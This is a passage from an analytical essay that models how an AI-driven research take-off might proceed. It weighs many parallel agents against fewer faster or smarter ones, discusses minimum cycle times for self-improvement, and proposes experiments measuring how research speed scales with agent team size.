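With λ at 0.7, a hundred fast agents make four times as much progress as 10,000 slow ones. With λ at 0.4, they make 16 times as much, and multiplying the workforce by fifty helps about as much as making the existing agents five times as fast. The larger the penalty for adding agents, the more a laboratory gains by running fewer, faster ones. Someone who expects coordination problems to prevent a take-off therefore also has to explain why the laboratory wouldn't do that.

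One reason is that agents are hard to speed up. A language model writes one token at a time, so giving an agent a hundred times as many chips doesn't make it a hundred times as fast. Speeding it up takes faster chips, smaller models or more efficient software, and a laboratory may have to give up some total work to do it. With λ at 0.7, a hundred agents have to run at 25 times human speed to match 10,000 agents at human speed.

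Waiting for experiments is a bigger obstacle. In the *autoresearch* project, each training run takes five minutes. If an agent also spends five minutes thinking between runs, thinking a hundred times as fast doesn't quite double its pace. A hundred of these faster agents would work about 50 times as fast as one agent at human speed. With enough chips for all their experiments, 10,000 agents at human speed would work 630 times as fast as one. The hundred faster agents would outpace the 10,000 only if an agent at human speed spent less than about 3% of its time waiting.

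This comparison is somewhat unfair to the fast team. Ten thousand agents need a hundred times as many chips for their experiments as a hundred agents do, and a laboratory with a fixed stock may not have that many. Agents can also analyse earlier results while they wait, or pause so that other agents can use their chips. But if the next decision depends on an experiment's result, thinking faster doesn't make that result arrive sooner.

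Decisions that people keep for themselves would also hold back fast agents. An agent that works a hundred times as fast as a person loses the equivalent of a hundred days of human work for every working day it waits for approval. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* makes a similar point about society as a whole with a thought experiment. If technology advanced ten times as fast but people didn't speed up, it would be as if everyone were awake for only one hour and forty minutes a day.

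### A minimum time for each cycle

Each round of self-improvement takes some time, however fast the agents think. Forethought calls this the *generation time*, the time it takes to get from one AI system to an improved one that can start on the next improvement. It differs from the doubling time, which also depends on how much each round improves the system.

An early model by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff shows why generation time matters. In the model, computer speeds are doubling every two years when AI researchers running on those computers take over the work of speeding them up. The first doubling takes two years. The researchers then think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, then six months, then three. Infinitely many doublings would fit into four years.

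That result requires the generation time to shrink towards zero, which Forethought thinks is very unlikely. Designing a successor to the machines that print today's most advanced chips could take decades, and improving the main stage of a model's training takes months. An agent can improve its own scaffolding in seconds, but it would probably soon run out of useful changes if the model itself stayed the same.

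A minimum generation time rules out infinite growth in finite time, but it may not slow the early stages much. Suppose each cycle doubles the quality of the software, the first takes six months, and each later one takes half as long as the one before. The table shows how a minimum would affect the first ten doublings.

| Minimum time per cycle | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|
| None | 12 months |
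| One week | 13 months |
| Two months | 25 months |

Even if each cycle takes at least two months, the software becomes about a thousand times better in just over two years. The minimum has little effect at first because the early cycles take longer than two months anyway, and those cycles account for much of the total time.

Progress can also keep accelerating after cycles stop getting shorter, if each cycle brings a larger percentage gain than the last. If successive two-month cycles made software two, three, four, five, six and seven times better, it would improve about 5,000-fold in a year. Growth would keep speeding up without ever becoming infinite. If every cycle brought the same percentage gain, growth would be exponential, possibly very fast, until the software neared its limits.

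Forethought expects a period of rising growth rates, followed by something like that steady exponential. It also suggests requiring leading AI companies to report their generation times, especially for the main stage of training and for reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. These figures would show whether automation was shortening each cycle or only producing more work within it.

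### What smarter agents can do that more agents can't

Faster agents reach the same ideas sooner, while smarter agents may have ideas that no number of weaker agents would have. This is why Tadepalli separates capability from efficiency.

In Tadepalli's model, unlimited copies of an AI system can raise research effort only to this maximum:

maximum effort = human effort × (1 / human-only share of tasks)^(1/(1 − ε))

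As before, ε measures how easily one research task can replace another. At Tadepalli's central value of 0.61, halving the human-only share raises the maximum almost sixfold. The table gives the full formula's results for different amounts of AI work. Each entry is total research effort as a multiple of what the human staff would achieve without AI, before any penalty for working in parallel.

| AI work, relative to human work | AI can do 90% of tasks | 95% of tasks | 99% of tasks |
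|---|---|---|---|
| 100 times | 68 | 91 | 101 |
| 1,000 times | 207 | 515 | 959 |
| 10,000 times | 315 | 1,360 | 7,790 |

If a laboratory has 1,000 times as much AI work as human work, and its AI can do 90% of tasks, running ten times as many copies would raise research effort by only about 50%. Improving the AI until it could do 99% of tasks would raise research effort 4.6-fold with no extra copies. But with only 100 times as much AI work as human work, the same improvement would add less than 50%, because the laboratory would have to spread a limited amount of AI work over more tasks.

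Forecasts that use the standard growth equation, such as Forethought's simulation, convert a more capable model into an equivalent number of extra copies. Most of those copies may therefore stand for better thinking rather than more agents. If so, a limit on how many agents can usefully work at once is a weaker objection to the equation than it seems.

With λ at 0.6, doubling the number of agents makes research about 1.5 times as fast. Suppose each of ten equal, modest improvements in capability speeds up research by the same factor. Together they make research 64 times as fast, the same gain the equation predicts from 1,024 times as many agents, but the laboratory has no additional agents to coordinate. The equation may therefore be roughly right about how fast research would go, even though it is wrong about what that many agents could do.

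Faster or smarter agents can make up for a limit on their number only if each improvement in capability keeps helping as much as the last. Studies of human productivity can show how much better a good researcher is than an average one, but nobody has data on researchers far better than the best people. The benefit of each improvement could shrink, as it does when the remaining work is mostly waiting for experiments, or it could grow. An AI that could relate findings from every field might easily find improvements that had been nearly impossible for anyone before it, so the diminishing returns that human researchers face might be a poor guide to its first year of work.

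This effect is stronger in some fields than in others. *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* models the "marginal returns to intelligence", the extra progress from making AI smarter, and finds that AI's effect on a field depends on how many of the field's research tasks AI does, how productive it is at them and how severe the bottlenecks are. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* predicts that progress will speed up most in fields that can advance through reasoning or simulation, such as mathematics and computer science, and less in fields where experiments are slow or expensive, such as particle physics and drug development.

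AI research has features of both groups. A better optimiser may need only minutes of testing on a small model, while a new way of training the largest models may need weeks on thousands of chips. Smarter agents might concentrate on ideas they can test quickly, but they would still need slow experiments where small tests are misleading.

Unlike speed, intelligence can reduce the number of experiments. If a project needs a hundred day-long experiments, one after another, agents that think a hundred times as fast still need at least a hundred days. In *TasteVal*, Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with experimental compute as the best human experts. If that reduced the number of successive experiments by the same factor, the project would take about 43 days. Better judgement would thus save more time than any increase in thinking speed, although even a perfect researcher might need to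 check a result that nobody could predict.

Trammell mentions another advantage of AI researchers, unrelated to speed or intelligence: they presumably won't leave to start a rival company. Some growth models suggest that this would greatly help technological progress. However, departing staff also carry ideas between companies, so fewer departures could slow the laboratories that would have learned from them.

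### Testing larger and larger teams

Trammell's proposed NanoGPT experiment, in which larger and larger teams work for a fixed time, could show how many agents a laboratory can use. The researchers would look for the team size at which extra agents mostly repeat work or need more coordination, then measure how much that size increases with better coordination tools.

Comparing the gains alone would be misleading. A large team may find the easy improvements in an hour and spend the rest of the day on hard ones, so its progress would slow even if its agents coordinated perfectly. The researchers need to separate the efficiency lost by working in parallel from the growing difficulty of the problem.

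One way to estimate λ is to measure how long teams of different sizes take to reach the same result. If ten agents need 16 days to cut training time to a level that a thousand agents reach in one day, then a hundred times as many agents are 16 times as fast, which gives a λ of 0.6. Both teams have got equally far into the problem, so its rising difficulty affects them about equally.

Testing different numbers of agents could reveal a cap. If a hundred agents are four times as fast as ten, but a thousand are only 1.6 times as fast as a hundred, λ has fallen from 0.6 to 0.2, and the laboratory is running out of ways to use more agents.

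The researchers would also have to decide how to share out the chips. If every agent gets its own chips for experiments, the test measures coordination. If every team gets the same number of chips regardless of its size, larger teams can run fewer experiments per agent, as they would in a software intelligence explosion. Running both versions would show how much of the slowdown came from a shortage of chips.

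To estimate φ, the researchers would need to repeat the whole experiment as AI software improved. Suppose a laboratory can use at most 300 agents, and that better software then lets it run four times as many equally able agents on the same chips. With λ at 0.6 and β at 0.5, acceleration would continue only if the laboratory could now use more than about 950 agents. The experiment should also let the agents improve their own coordination tools, because a laboratory in a take-off would have them do so.

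This would be expensive, but a large AI company could afford it. A thousand agents with eight chips each would use 192,000 chip-hours in a day, about 14 times as many as Prime Intellect's agents used in their two-week run in May. Each team size would need several runs, because agents' results on this problem depend heavily on luck.

The NanoGPT problem is unusually easy to divide among agents because tests are quick and their results are clear. If adding agents beyond 300 didn't speed up work on it, the limit would probably be lower in research where experiments take weeks. If teams were still getting faster at 10,000 agents, researchers would need to repeat the test on a problem with slower experiments before applying the result to frontier models.
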